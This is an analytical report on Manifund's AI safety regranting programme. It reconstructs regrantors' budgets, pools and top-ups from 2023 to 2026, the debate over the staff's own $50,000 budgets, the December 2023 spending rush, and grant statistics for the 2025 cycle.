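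### The budgets Manifund's staff gave themselves

The sharpest argument about selection was over two of the small regrantors of 2023, Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg. They were Manifund's only staff and had given themselves budgets of $50,000 each, and they had married the month before.

An anonymous reader of the launch post objected to Weinberg's budget. She was young, had no record as a grantmaker and, as far as the reader could tell, had got the position through her relationship with the founder. The reader asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Others thought the comment needlessly harsh, and one rewrote it as a polite question about how Manifund had chosen its regrantors and handled the conflict of interest.

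Chen first explained how Weinberg got her job. He had needed someone to build the website for the first impact certificates, had seen her earlier programming work and hired her for six weeks. The job later became full-time. Before hiring her, he checked with Manifold for Charity's advisers and with Scott Alexander, the blogger running that round. This was a reasonable answer about the job but didn't address the budget, which Chen didn't claim to have discussed with the advisers.

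Chen defended the budgets as "dogfooding", a software term for using your own product. Manifund was building a site for regrantors, and he thought its makers needed to know what making a grant was like. The team also pointed out that most organisations of this kind have their staff make the grants.

Weinberg was more troubled by her budget than Chen was. She agreed that she wasn't qualified to be a grantmaker in the usual sense, and had at first told Chen she didn't want the role. But she wrote nearly all of the site's code, and within a few weeks her own grants had led her to change the questions regrantors answered in their write-ups, how projects set funding targets and how the site displayed projects that still needed money. She also argued that the $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

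Several readers accepted that the staff should try out the site but couldn't see why it took $50,000 each. One suggested $50, or pretend money. Linchuan Zhang, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that nobody learns to make serious decisions with $50, and that applicants behave differently when there is no real grant on offer, but was sympathetic to a budget of $5,000 or $10,000. Another reader agreed and proposed that the staff make each grant a fifth of the size. The same reader noted that Manifold Markets depends on people taking play money seriously, which made it awkward for its founder to argue that only real money would work.

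Chen disagreed with all of them. He said that $10,000 covers a month or two of someone's salary after tax, so it amounts to one grant. That is true of grants that support a full-time researcher, but it doesn't fit Chen's own later grants. The 30 or so listed on Manifund's dashboard for the 2025 cycle average about $3,000, and none is above $10,000. At that average, $10,000 would have funded three practice grants and $50,000 about sixteen. Dogfooding is therefore a good reason to have given the staff budgets, but a weaker reason for the size of those budgets.

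One reader, who wasn't fully satisfied with Chen's answer, thought that the anonymous donor was the person entitled to object. Another said there would be no problem if the donors already saw the staff as grantmakers, but that it would be bad if the news surprised them. Weinberg replied that she and Chen had told their primary donor in advance.

This helps Manifund less than it seems to, because the small budgets came mainly from SFF's grant, not from D. Manifund was free to use that grant as it liked. But if the test is whether the funders would have been surprised, SFF's view matters more than D's, and neither Chen nor Weinberg mentioned telling SFF.

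Manifund has stood by its choice of Weinberg. In 2026, after she had moved to the AI safety research centre Constellation, it listed her among the past regrantors it would like back and noted her marriage to Chen in the same entry. It credited her with supporting Timaeus early on.

### Whom Manifund wanted in 2026

In its 2026 post, Manifund named 34 people it would be excited to have as regrantors. Many had already agreed, but some hadn't yet replied. Manifund also simplified its criteria, so that a good regrantor now needed at least one of "taste, dealflow, and hustle", and preferably more. Dealflow is the supply of promising projects that reach a person, and hustle is roughly the energy to find more. Manifund still ideally wanted regrantors to spend five hours a month on the role, but thought even quite busy people could be great regrantors if their jobs led them to good opportunities.

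Manifund said it was happy with every past regrantor, "possibly excepting Qualy the Lightbulb". It was trying to recruit many of them and raise money on their reputations, so it had little reason to say otherwise, and its praise is less informative than their names.

Fifteen of the 34 had been regrantors before. All five of D's choices from 2023 are among them, compared with five (Abramovitch, Araujo, Becker, Kidd and Weinberg) of the eleven small regrantors. Chen, another of the eleven, runs the programme and would have little need to list himself. This is surprising given the marks from 2023, when Manifund preferred the small regrantors as a group. It may have since come to value D's picks more because some of their grants turned out well, such as Hubinger's to Timaeus and the one from Hendrycks that led to a widely used test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. Well-known names also look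 better in an appeal to donors.

Only half of the first ten regrantors from 2025 are on the list. The missing five are the three who made no grants, plus Hobbhahn and Lauren Mangla, who made several, so a missing name doesn't prove that Manifund was disappointed with that regrantor.

Manifund was now relying less on unknown people. It described a feedback loop in which people who had made good decisions would get more money to give, and most of the newcomers it named already had a record of some kind. One was Zhang, who had questioned the size of the staff budgets and had been the source of an early grant to Manifold Markets. Four others were founders or researchers whom Manifund's regrantors had funded early, including Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk.

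Manifund admitted that its past grants had leaned towards technical research, and it wanted more people who thought about policy and advocacy. It named five such people, including Araujo and Michael Trazzi, who organises protests against the race to build AI. If it had found the money, Manifund could have started on this three years earlier, when its waiting list included specialists in European policy and in an AI moratorium.

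Manifund also wanted regrantors who would connect it to other countries, fields and age groups, and said its list "could use more of this". It named one person in this category, Noah Birnbaum, a college student whom it valued for the chance to influence young people's careers. Birnbaum was on leave from college to work at Constellation, where Weinberg and Mangla had also worked.

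## Setting the budgets: who held how much in 2023, 2024 and 2025

In 2023 Manifund promised its regrantors about $2.55 million but had about $1.8 million to cover this. It raised $2.25 million for 2025, but by January 2026 it had handed out budgets totaling $1.75 million.

Manifund's site shows each regrantor's budget as an account balance. Kidd's page, for example, shows a $50,000 deposit from the "Manifund Bank" in 2023 and each grant as a payment out. He can spend the balance on grants but can't withdraw it. These pages record budgets that Manifund doesn't seem to have announced anywhere else, which matters most for 2024.

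### 2023: sixteen people, two sizes

| Name | Post | Budget (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | $400,000, then $450,000 |
| Tristan Hume | Anthropic | $400,000 |
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | $400,000 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Later at Situational Awareness | $400,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Ran a crypto fund | $50,000, then $100,000 |
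| Renan Araujo | Rethink Priorities | $50,000 |
| Joel Becker | Ran projects in effective altruism | $50,000 |
| Austin Chen | Manifold and Manifund | $50,000 |
| Isaak Freeman | Mathematics student at Berkeley | $50,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | $50,000 |
| Gavriel Kleinwaks | 1Day Sooner, a health research charity | $50,000 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Blogger on AI | $50,000 |
| Nuño Sempere | Researcher and forecaster | $50,000 |
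| Ted Suzman | ARC Evals, now METR | $50,000 |
| Rachel Weinberg | Manifund | $50,000 |

The names of the eleven small regrantors come from a Manifund page that lists users, with regrantors at the top. D's five come first, then these eleven, then Neel Nanda. The eleven are almost certainly the right people, because Manifund counted eleven small regrantors in its review of the year and Nanda's first deposit arrived in 2024. Some of the posts on that page, most clearly Aschenbrenner's, are from after 2023.

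Nine of the 14 regrantors at the launch had small budgets. Seven of those nine are probably among these eleven, since Kidd, Araujo, Becker and Sempere joined later. The other two were Qualy the Lightbulb, who withdrew, and someone Manifund hasn't named. Manifund's page about the programme gives "~12 regrantors", perhaps because the staff wrote it before they finished recruiting.

The launch post gave only a range for the budgets, but Manifund gave the two sizes in its replies to readers. Grants by two regrantors are consistent with those sizes. Kleinwaks gave $41,700 for work on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light and wrote that a $50,000 budget was enough to pay for the whole project. Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 to a single set of alignment research projects, in equal halves two months apart.

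### Promising more than the pool held

Manifund promised five large regrantors $400,000 each, or $2 million in total, from a pool of $1.4 million. It promised eleven small regrantors $50,000 each, or $550,000 in total, from a pool of $400,000. The budgets therefore exceeded the pools by 43% for the large regrantors and about 38% for the small ones. If everyone had tried to spend their full budget, both pools would have run out with more than a quarter of the promised money undelivered.

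At first, the small pool had nine regrantors with $50,000 each, who could together spend $450,000, or $50,000 more than the pool held. The gap grew because Manifund added four regrantors and lost two.

Manifund gave regrantors budgets that added up to more money than it had. It has said it did this deliberately with the small regrantors, because it expected some of them not to spend their full budgets. It hasn't said so about the large regrantors, but it described their $400,000 as a maximum, and the arithmetic is so similar that it was probably deliberate there too.

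Manifund could leave less money unused by promising more than it had, in case some regrantors didn't spend their budgets. If it had promised only the money it held, each of the five large regrantors would have got $280,000. If two of them then made no grants, $560,000 would have sat unused while the other three ran out. With $400,000 each, those three could have given away $1.2 million, leaving only $200,000 unused.

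Manifund had good reason to expect inactivity, since more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants after about four months. Chen told readers of the launch post that Manifund's regrantors had received their budgets a few weeks earlier and were making grants more slowly than expected.

This works better with many regrantors than with a few. As a rough illustration, suppose each person independently has an even chance of spending the whole budget or none of it. The large pool runs out if at least four of its five regrantors spend, which happens about 19% of the time. The small pool runs out only if at least nine of its eleven do, which happens about 3% of the time. Real regrantors usually spend part of their budgets, so the true odds were different, but a pool shared by five people still runs out much more easily.

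The illustration also assumes that people decide separately, but a shared deadline gives them all a reason to spend in the same few weeks, as some of the large regrantors did in December 2023.

Manifund promised its large regrantors more than their shared pot held, so how much of the $400,000 each could give depended on how fast the others spent. Once Aschenbrenner had used his full amount, $1 million remained for four people whose original budgets totaled $1.6 million. It isn't clear whether Manifund explained this to them. A regrantor who didn't know might have waited for a better project and then found that the money was gone.

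### Rewards for the active

In the first month or so of the programme, Manifund raised the budgets of Hubinger and Abramovitch by $50,000 each. It was pleased with the grants they had started, and both had been approaching promising people as well as reading the proposals on the site. The increase doubled Abramovitch's budget and raised Hubinger's by an eighth.

The increases raised the total promised for the year to $2.65 million. Manifund didn't announce any new money to pay for them, and if there was none, the promises were 47% more than the two pools held. The increases made an overrun a little more likely, but they went to the regrantors Manifund most expected to use them. In its review, Manifund said it had wanted to encourage Hubinger to keep finding good opportunities. He made nine grants over the year, some before his increase.

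Regrantors could also, in principle, transfer part of their budgets to each other. During the argument over the staff's budgets, Chen said that Weinberg felt uneasy about hers and might give part of what remained to another regrantor, but there is no sign that she did.

### 2024: two budgets and three lower limits

| Name | Post | Budget | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | $250,000 | Deposit on his account |
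| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | Deposit on his account |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | At least $250,000 | Grant to what became AI Frontiers |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Situational Awareness | At least $200,000 | Grant to Epoch AI |
| Adam Gleave | FAR AI | At least $100,000 | Grant to SaferAI |
| Joel Becker | Later at METR | Unknown | Manifund says he took part every year |

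Kidd's budget is the best documented of the year. His account page shows a $250,000 deposit about twelve months before a grant to the project Luthien. Manifund's dashboard dates that grant to April 2025, so the deposit was made in about April 2024, the month in which Manifund had planned to launch its second round. Kidd also wrote that year that he had five times the budget of the year before, and five times $50,000 is $250,000.

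The extra money changed what he was willing to fund. In 2023 he gave Timaeus $20,000, half the estimated cost of one research paper, because his budget was limited. In 2024 he gave $39,000 to a free textbook on AI safety, partly because he had five times as much to give and could hold the book to the standard he would have set for a $7,800 grant a year earlier. A bigger budget can therefore lower a regrantor's standard for each dollar as well as pay for more grants. This is sensible if the regrantor would otherwise leave money unspent, but wasteful if another regrantor has better uses for it.

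The only guide to the budgets of Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and Gleave is the size of their largest known grants, all of which Richardson discussed in his review. Each grant sets a lower limit on the regrantor's budget, assuming the money wasn't left over from 2023. That assumption seems safe because the large regrantors had used up that year's pool. Gleave's budget could easily have been much higher than his limit. In March 2025 Manifund's regranting page quoted his praise for Timaeus, which suggests that he had supported it as well as SaferAI.

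Hubinger may belong on the list too. He and Becker together gave ChinaTalk about $38,000, in grants that Manifund dates from September 2023 to August 2024. Becker gave $17,550 of that in his first six months, so Hubinger may well have made the later grant, though he could have used money left over from an earlier balance.

The five known budgets add up to $1.05 million. Manifund had planned a pool of $1.5 million. If it raised that much and promised no more than it had, at most $450,000 was left for Becker and the remaining regrantors, enough for nine budgets at the 2023 minimum, or for one the size of Kidd's and a few small ones. If Manifund over-promised again, their budgets could have totaled more.

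Manifund's dashboard provides a check on this. Going by its figures, regrantors gave about $1.2 million between the end of 2023 and the start of the 2025 cycle, though rounding could move that total by about $100,000 either way.

The dates are a bigger source of error. The $1.2 million covers grants made between January 2024 and March 2025, some of which may not have come from 2024 budgets. In January 2024, Hendrycks made his $190,000 grant for a test of dangerous knowledge, probably with 2023 money. If Manifund left that grant out of its 2023 total, the 2024 budgets paid for only about $1.0 million of the $1.2 million.

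Regrantors also carried money into the next cycle, which creates an error in the other direction. The payments on Kidd's account page add up to about $168,000 of his $250,000 by the end of March 2025, so he still had about $82,000 when the 2025 cycle began. His first grants in that cycle, including $20,000 to Luthien, came from this old balance, since the page shows no new deposit before them. Nanda seems to have carried over up to $100,000. Counting both carryovers would bring the grants made from 2024 budgets to about $1.4 million.

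The regrantors' 2024 budgets probably funded between $1.0 million and $1.4 million of grants, which the planned $1.5 million pool would have covered.

### 2025: from ten names to thirteen budgets

When Manifund announced the first ten regrantors for 2025, it said only that each would have at least $100,000. By January 2026, its regranting page listed thirteen people with individual amounts.

| Name | Post | Budget in January 2026 |
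|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $350,000 |
| Joel Becker | METR | $200,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research, a research consultancy | $150,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | $125,000 |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | $125,000 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Investor, later at the AI company Mechanize | $100,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | — | $100,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | $100,000 |
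| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which tests AI models | $100,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | $100,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | $100,000 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, then AI Futures Project | $100,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force, which works on AI security | $100,000 |

Aidan O'Gara of Longview was among the first ten regrantors but not among the thirteen, so a lack of suitable projects is a less likely reason that he made no grants. Besiroglu and Thiergart also made none, but they probably kept their places.

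The last few names are uncertain. Without O'Gara, nine of the original ten remain. Perez, Bates, Kidd, Abramovitch and Chen also made grants in the cycle, which makes fourteen people for thirteen budgets. Chen is the most likely to have been left out, because he runs the programme and could have had a separate staff budget. He gave about $92,000 in the cycle, so he must have had at least that much from some source. If Chen was on the list, either Besiroglu or Thiergart probably wasn't.

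A remark by Hobbhahn supports the $100,000 figure. In December 2025 he gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and described it as about half of what he had left, so he had about $50,000 before that grant. He had already given about $41,000 that cycle, which brings the total to about $91,000. This is roughly consistent with $100,000, since "about half" was an approximation.

Manifund hasn't explained why Nanda had three and a half times as much as most of the others. He may have been popular with donors, who could add to a particular regrantor's budget, or Manifund may have liked his earlier grants. The launch announcement gave no individual amounts, so it is impossible to tell whether he started with $350,000 or reached it through top-ups.

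### Top-ups and old balances

By the end of the cycle, four people had given more than their January budgets:

- Nanda had given about $450,000, or $100,000 more.
- Becker had given about $351,000, or $151,000 more.
- Kidd had given about $214,000, or $114,000 more.
- Leech had given about $168,000, or $18,000 more.

These totals are sums of the grants on Manifund's dashboard, which rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand. The extra money could have come from top-ups or from money left over from 2024, and the timing helps to tell which.

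Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI safety, preserves a copy of Manifund's list from 20 March 2026. The list still showed budgets of $350,000 for Nanda, $200,000 for Becker and $150,000 for Leech. But Nanda had given more than $410,000 by the end of February, so at least $60,000 must have come from outside his listed budget. The obvious source is his $250,000 from 2024. Kidd had also given more than $100,000 long before March, and he is known to have had an old balance of about $82,000.

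Becker and Leech, by contrast, seem to have had their budgets raised. By the date of that copy, Becker had given almost exactly $200,000. In April he gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, so someone had probably just raised his budget by about that amount. Leech had given about $148,000 by March and gave another $20,000 in May. He wasn't on the small or large lists of 2023, and there is no record of a 2024 budget for him, so a top-up is the simpler explanation in his case too.

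Bates's top-up is the only one with figures from before and after. In January 2026 Bates gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, and in February another $50,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of very capable AI. These grants used up the original $100,000. By 20 March the listed budget was $125,000. The timing suggests Manifund topped up Bates's account because it was empty, but the dashboard shows no further grants from Bates by the end of June.

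### From $2.25 million to $2.1 million

The 5% contribution towards running costs probably explains why the dashboard gives the cycle's budget as $2.1 million rather than $2.25 million. That still leaves a gap of about $350,000 between the dashboard's budget and the $1.75 million handed out by January. Later additions can account for most of it:

| Part of the budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Thirteen budgets in January 2026 | $1,750,000 |
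| Becker's likely top-up | About $150,000 |
| Chen's grants, if he wasn't one of the thirteen | About $92,000 |
| Kidd's extra grants that his 2024 balance can't explain | About $32,000 |
| Bates's top-up | $25,000 |
| Leech's likely top-up | About $18,000 |
| Total | About $2,067,000 |

The total rounds to $2.1 million, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that every line is right. If the dashboard's figure includes money carried over from 2024, for example, some of the top-ups would have to be smaller.

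If the reconstruction is roughly correct, regrantors used less of the 2025 money than the dashboard suggests. The dashboard shows that they gave $2.0 million of the $2.1 million available. But about $180,000 of that seems to have come from Nanda's and Kidd's 2024 balances, so only about $1.8 million came from 2025 budgets. Besiroglu's and Thiergart's unused budgets would explain most of the unspent 2025 money.

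Manifund budgeted more cautiously in January 2026 than in 2023, promising about 80% of the money it had for grants rather than about 140%. Holding money back let it add regrantors during the year, reward those who were using their budgets, and avoid having to refuse good grants because the pool was empty. The drawback is that money sits in Manifund's account while it decides who deserves more, which is awkward for a programme whose main selling point is speed. The 2023 overrun would be a natural reason for the change, but Manifund hasn't said whether it was.

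### The largest budget's share and the plans for 2026

The largest budget has never been much more than a fifth of the total, and all of Manifund's plans for 2026 would make it considerably smaller.

| Year or plan | All budgets together | Money available | Largest budget | Share of all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, before top-ups | $2.55 million | $1.8 million | $400,000 (five people) | 16% |
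| 2024 | At least $1.05 million | $1.5 million planned | At least $250,000 | Unknown |
| 2025, in January 2026 | $1.75 million | About $2.1 million | $350,000 | 20% |
| 2026, $2 million plan | $1 million to $1.5 million | $2 million | $100,000 | 7% to 10% |
| 2026, $5 million plan | $4 million | $5 million | $200,000 | 5% |

On this measure, Nanda's share in 2025 was bigger than anyone's in 2023. But the five people at the top in 2023 together held 78% of all the money promised, compared with 54% for the five largest budgets in 2025. The smallest budget also doubled, from $50,000 to $100,000. So an ordinary regrantor had more to give in 2025, both in dollars and relative to the people at the top.

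In 2023, a regrantor's budget depended on who had picked them. D's nominees got eight times as much as the staff's choices, even though some of the staff's choices turned out to be more active. Under the $5 million plan for 2026, budgets would depend on experience instead, and the 15 "proven" regrantors would get three-quarters of the starting money.

Under that plan, a regrantor with a proven record would start with four times as much as a newcomer, but the plan doesn't define "proven". Becker and Hubinger would surely qualify, but Ngo, who gave most of his 2025 money to one organisation, would be harder to classify. Few of the 2025 grants are old enough to judge by results, so Manifund would have to rely partly on whether the decisions looked good at the time.

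Under the $2 million plan, every regrantor would start with the same amount, and Manifund would keep between $500,000 and $1 million for those who were making exciting grants. That reserve is a larger share of the total than the one in January 2026. Differences between regrantors' budgets would then depend mostly on what they did during the year, rather than on what Manifund thought of them beforehand.

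Manifund's follow-up post describes a slightly different plan. Manifund wrote that if it raised $2 million, it would love to give $50,000 to each person it had named as a possible regrantor. Funding all 34 people would cost $1.7 million and leave $300,000 for top-ups. There would be more than twice as many regrantors as in the earlier version, each with half as much money. Manifund may have expected many of the 34 to say no, which would bring the two versions closer together.

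A $50,000 starting budget would be a large cut for the 2025 regrantors. Nanda's budget would fall by six-sevenths and Becker's by three-quarters. They might have ended up with more, because both worked at AI companies by then and Manifund hoped that employees of such companies would pay for part of their own budgets. But $50,000 wouldn't cover most of the largest grants of the previous cycle. Nanda gave Forethought $200,000, and Becker's support for Lyptus came to $150,000. To make grants of that size in 2026, a regrantor would need a top-up, their own savings or contributions from several colleagues.

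## Getting the budgets spent

Regrantors gave away almost all the money Manifund had for them in 2023 and in the 2025 cycle. In 2023 they nearly didn't, because five people held most of the money and much of it was still unspent a couple of weeks before the end of the year.

| 2023 | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 11 |
| Pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
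| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Pool divided by grants supported | About $93,000 | About $10,000 |

The first four rows come from Manifund's review of the year. Some projects count in both columns. Timaeus, for example, received money from Hubinger and from three small regrantors.

Manifund was disappointed with how little the large regrantors did, but the gap per person is modest. The large regrantors supported an average of three grants each, against 3.7 for the small regrantors, and both groups initiated an average of exactly one. Hubinger raises the large group's average considerably, though, because he made nine grants. That leaves six for the other four people, plus any of his that they also backed. Hume, for example, also funded MATS and Apollo Research.

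Much of the large pool went to four projects. Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 to research that Ethan Perez was mentoring. Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December, and Hume gave MATS $150,000. Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a fourth project in January 2024, probably from his 2023 budget. These grants total almost $1.1 million, including Abramovitch's share of the Apollo funding, which came from the small pool.

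### Why busy people make big grants

Manifund said $400,000 was too little to win much time from people as busy as D's picks, although the small regrantors had an eighth as much and were keener. The explanation is more plausible if a grant takes about the same time to assess whatever its size, because a busy person with $400,000 can then save many hours by making one large grant instead of fifteen small ones.

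Aschenbrenner's grant came about in much the same way. Perez told him that the projects badly needed computing power and credits for using AI models, and Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 within days. Two months later he looked at their progress, learned that they were still short of money and gave another $200,000. He knew Perez's work and trusted his judgement, so he had little to investigate.

Becker, who took the other approach, estimated that his eight grants in 2023, totaling $51,000, would have taken about 59 hours if he hadn't deliberately spent longer on them for fun and practice. That is more than seven hours per grant, or roughly $860 given away per hour.

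But the second half of Manifund's explanation, that the budget was too small to bother with, doesn't fit Gleave's later grants. Gleave's account shows that he gave away only $35,530 of his $400,000 from 2023, in two grants. Around April 2024 Manifund gave him a smaller budget of $225,000. By February 2025 he had made six grants from it worth about $202,000, nearly six times what he gave from the first budget. They included $50,000 to Timaeus and $1,500 towards a researcher's trip to a conference. He may have had more time in the second year, or seen better proposals, but he clearly didn't need more than $400,000 to take an interest in regranting.

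### What a small regrantor found

Becker had expected his large professional network to bring him projects, and wrote afterwards that he had been "pretty wrong" about this. Only one of his eight grants, to the Australian policy group Good Ancestors, came from asking people he knew for recommendations. He suspected that leads come mostly from talking to people in person, which he had done little of that year. He also thought that the best kind of tip is that a particular person should start a particular organisation, but that his budget was too small to act on one because it would cost more than $50,000.

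He still thought he could have placed over $400,000 in five months without changing how he looked for projects, and he would have been comfortable handling about $1 million part-time. Yet he felt that his returns fell sharply after about the first $10,000. His best grant by far was the $7,200 to Robert Long, which he had known from the first day he wanted to make. After that, he wrote, a donor was betting on his taste rather than on anything he knew that others didn't.

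If a regrantor's main advantage is knowing about one or two neglected projects, a donor gets most of the benefit from the first few thousand dollars and would do better to add regrantors than to raise budgets. Becker doubted that other regrantors had $200,000 to $500,000 of productive grants to make each year. He thought it a bad sign that more than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, Apollo and the Long-Term Future Fund, which he thought benefited little from regranting.

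### The rush of December 2023

At launch, Manifund planned to end the first round when the initial pool was spent or after six months. A deadline like that gives regrantors good reason to be choosy at first, because turning down a decent project saves the money for a better one. In the last week there is no later project to save for, so funding a decent project only has to be better than giving nothing.

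In the last couple of weeks of the year, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave sent in a batch of recommendations. Manifund had promised more than the pool held and hadn't expected so many at once, so it ran out of money and refused two grants. It apologised to both applicants, who may already have been counting on the money.

Manifund was glad the pool had gone to projects but unhappy about the timing. It doubted that the best opportunities had all turned up at the end of December, and thought the regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier in the year or funded the same ones sooner. It said it would set up future budgets so that nobody had a reason to wait until a week before they expired.

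The rush seems to have produced at least one good grant. Hendrycks's $190,000 grant was probably one of the late recommendations, given its date. It paid consultants to help a PhD student and an undergraduate write roughly 3,600 questions on weapons and hacking. These became WMDP, a standard test of whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from an AI model. Manifund now lists the grant among its greatest successes.

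Gleave's part in the rush is less clear. According to Manifund's review, he, Hendrycks and Hubinger "made use of their remaining budgets" at the end of the year. But the only grant on Gleave's account from around then is $25,000 for interpretability research, and he later returned $364,470 to Manifund. Both records could be right if Manifund meant that the shared pool was empty. The large regrantors' budgets added up to at least $600,000 more than that pool, so some of them were bound to finish the year with a balance that the pool couldn't cover. Gleave's balance would account for more than half of the excess. He may also have recommended one or both of the grants that Manifund refused, but Manifund hasn't said whose they were.

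### Three large grants from the second round

With their next budgets, some of the same people made the three grants that Richardson singled out in 2025 as poor fits for regranting.

Aschenbrenner again made a single large grant, giving Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. The project was confidential, so the public proposal contained very little detail, and other funders could not easily judge it or contribute. Epoch already had substantial funding, though not for this project, and Richardson wondered whether Epoch and its funders valued the project less than Epoch's other work. The benchmark also risked speeding up AI development, since companies can train models on the kind of automatically checkable tasks that benchmarks contain. Richardson would have preferred several smaller, more open grants, or the same sum from several regrantors.

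Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. He was advising the project at the time and later became its editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the site and thought Hendrycks's choice was reasonable, but asked what a donor gained by going through a regrantor. Donors who value the centre's work can give to it directly, and a grant to Hendrycks's own organisation makes no use of his ability to spot good work elsewhere.

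Hendrycks disputed the example because AI Frontiers had been online for only a couple of weeks. He said WMDP, a similar grant with a longer record, would be fairer to judge. He was right that it was too early to assess the results. But Richardson's objection would apply even if AI Frontiers succeeded, because the centre could have raised the same $250,000 from the same donor without Manifund.

Gleave's $100,000 grant to SaferAI raised a different worry. Richardson thought the group's leaders had little experience for how fast they planned to grow, a concern Gleave and SaferAI had raised themselves. More money might not help much if the leaders couldn't manage the new staff. Gleave defended the grant, saying SaferAI had done good work and was one of very few policy groups in the EU to have gained any traction, and the only one he could think of in France. Since SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's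 money, this seems the easiest of the three to defend as a regrant. It was also a large grant by Gleave's standards, taking about four-fifths of the $122,898 he had left a few months earlier.

Chen noticed that all three were grants of $100,000 or more, from one extremely busy regrantor, to an organisation that already had plenty of money. He suggested that regrantors keep this pattern in mind but didn't want to make it a rule. Sometimes it is right to put a whole budget into one project, and a proven organisation may do more with an extra dollar than a new organisation would.

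He also warned against waiting for several regrantors to agree. He recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the project was obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget should pay for it. Richardson's preference for shared grants could make this worse. Timaeus ended up with four regrantors, but Hubinger, who was as busy as anyone, put in $100,000 of the $143,000. Chen's warning signs, if applied strictly, would have counted against the Timaeus grant, which was Manifund's favourite. That grant differs from the other three because Timaeus was new and had no other research funding, which seems a better test than the size of the grant or how busy the regrantor is.

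### Money in instalments

Manifund doesn't seem to have published a new policy on expiring budgets, but the regrantors' accounts suggest that it changed its practice in two ways.

In 2025, Manifund let regrantors keep unspent money, so those who expected to keep it had no reason to hurry in the final week. Nanda still had about $133,000 from 2024 when Manifund gave him $250,000 more, and he kept both. Perez spent the last $40,000 of his budget in the months after the 2025 cycle ended, according to Manifund's page for him. In 2024, by contrast, Gleave's old balance went back to Manifund at about the same time as his new budget arrived.

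Manifund also paid out the larger budgets in stages. Becker's account shows that he started with $100,000, then received $50,000 in autumn 2025, after he had given away $72,000, and another $50,000 around the end of November. He had spent it all by January. Manifund added $150,000 in April 2026, and he gave that amount to Lyptus Research almost immediately. Kidd had spent most of his 2024 money before he received $100,000 in about June 2025. When that had fallen to around $10,000 in spring 2026, Manifund added $50,000 and then another $25,000 soon after.

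Under this system regrantors have to spend money to get more, so from the start they have a reason not to wait. This could tempt them to make weak grants just to show activity, but it leaves far less money idle if a regrantor turns out to be too busy. Manifund can also look at the first grants before paying for more.

### The 2025 cycle, person by person

Manifund's dashboard lists 146 grants for the 2025 cycle, totaling $1.98 million, an average of about $13,600. The totals below come from the dashboard's rounded amounts, and the last column shows how much of each person's giving went to the project they funded most.

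| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Average grant | Share to top project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | $20,000 | 44% |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | $32,000 | 43% |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $214,000 | $6,000 | 9% |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $19,000 | 58% |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | $40,000 | 83% |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | $55,000 | 91% |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
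| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 40% |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | $14,000 | 25% |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $3,000 | 11% |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | $8,000 | 30% |

Three more grants, worth $200 together, came from Sempere's and Freeman's old balances.

Becker gave more than his January budget because he received a top-up in April. Nanda also exceeded his budget, drawing on his leftover $133,000 and about $377,000 of new money, and he finished the cycle with about $61,000 unspent.

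Manifund had encouraged grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to get new projects started. Of the 146 grants, 86 were in that range, 54 were smaller and six were larger. The median grant was about $6,500, but the six largest made up a third of all the money.

Some regrantors still made the kind of concentrated bet that Richardson disliked. Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, and Leech gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. The two projects differed as candidates for regranting. Apart was already well established, though it was about to run out of money, while a large foundation might well pass over a film with an unusual subject.

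On his page, Hobbhahn offered $1,000 to $20,000 for small research projects, mostly on testing AI models or on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. He told applicants to keep it short because he didn't intend to spend more than five minutes on each grant, compared with Becker's seven hours. This wasn't necessarily careless, since he already knew several of the people he funded, and when he hadn't checked a project in detail he said so and gave about $3,000. He once gave $10,000 for a month of software work and another $10,000 when the month went well.

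His largest grant was $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he admitted wasn't the kind of thing he had meant to fund. He also thought institutions should be paying for its venue instead of many small donors. Four regrantors together gave Lightcone $135,000 during the cycle. Large, familiar organisations are easy to support when a regrantor has money left and little time, even if he set out to fund individuals.

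### Did the rush happen again?

| Quarter | Grants paid | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $480,000 | 24% |
| July to September 2025 | $260,000 | 13% |
| October to December 2025 | $400,000 | 20% |
| January to March 2026 | $582,000 | 29% |
| April to June 2026 | $261,000 | 13% |

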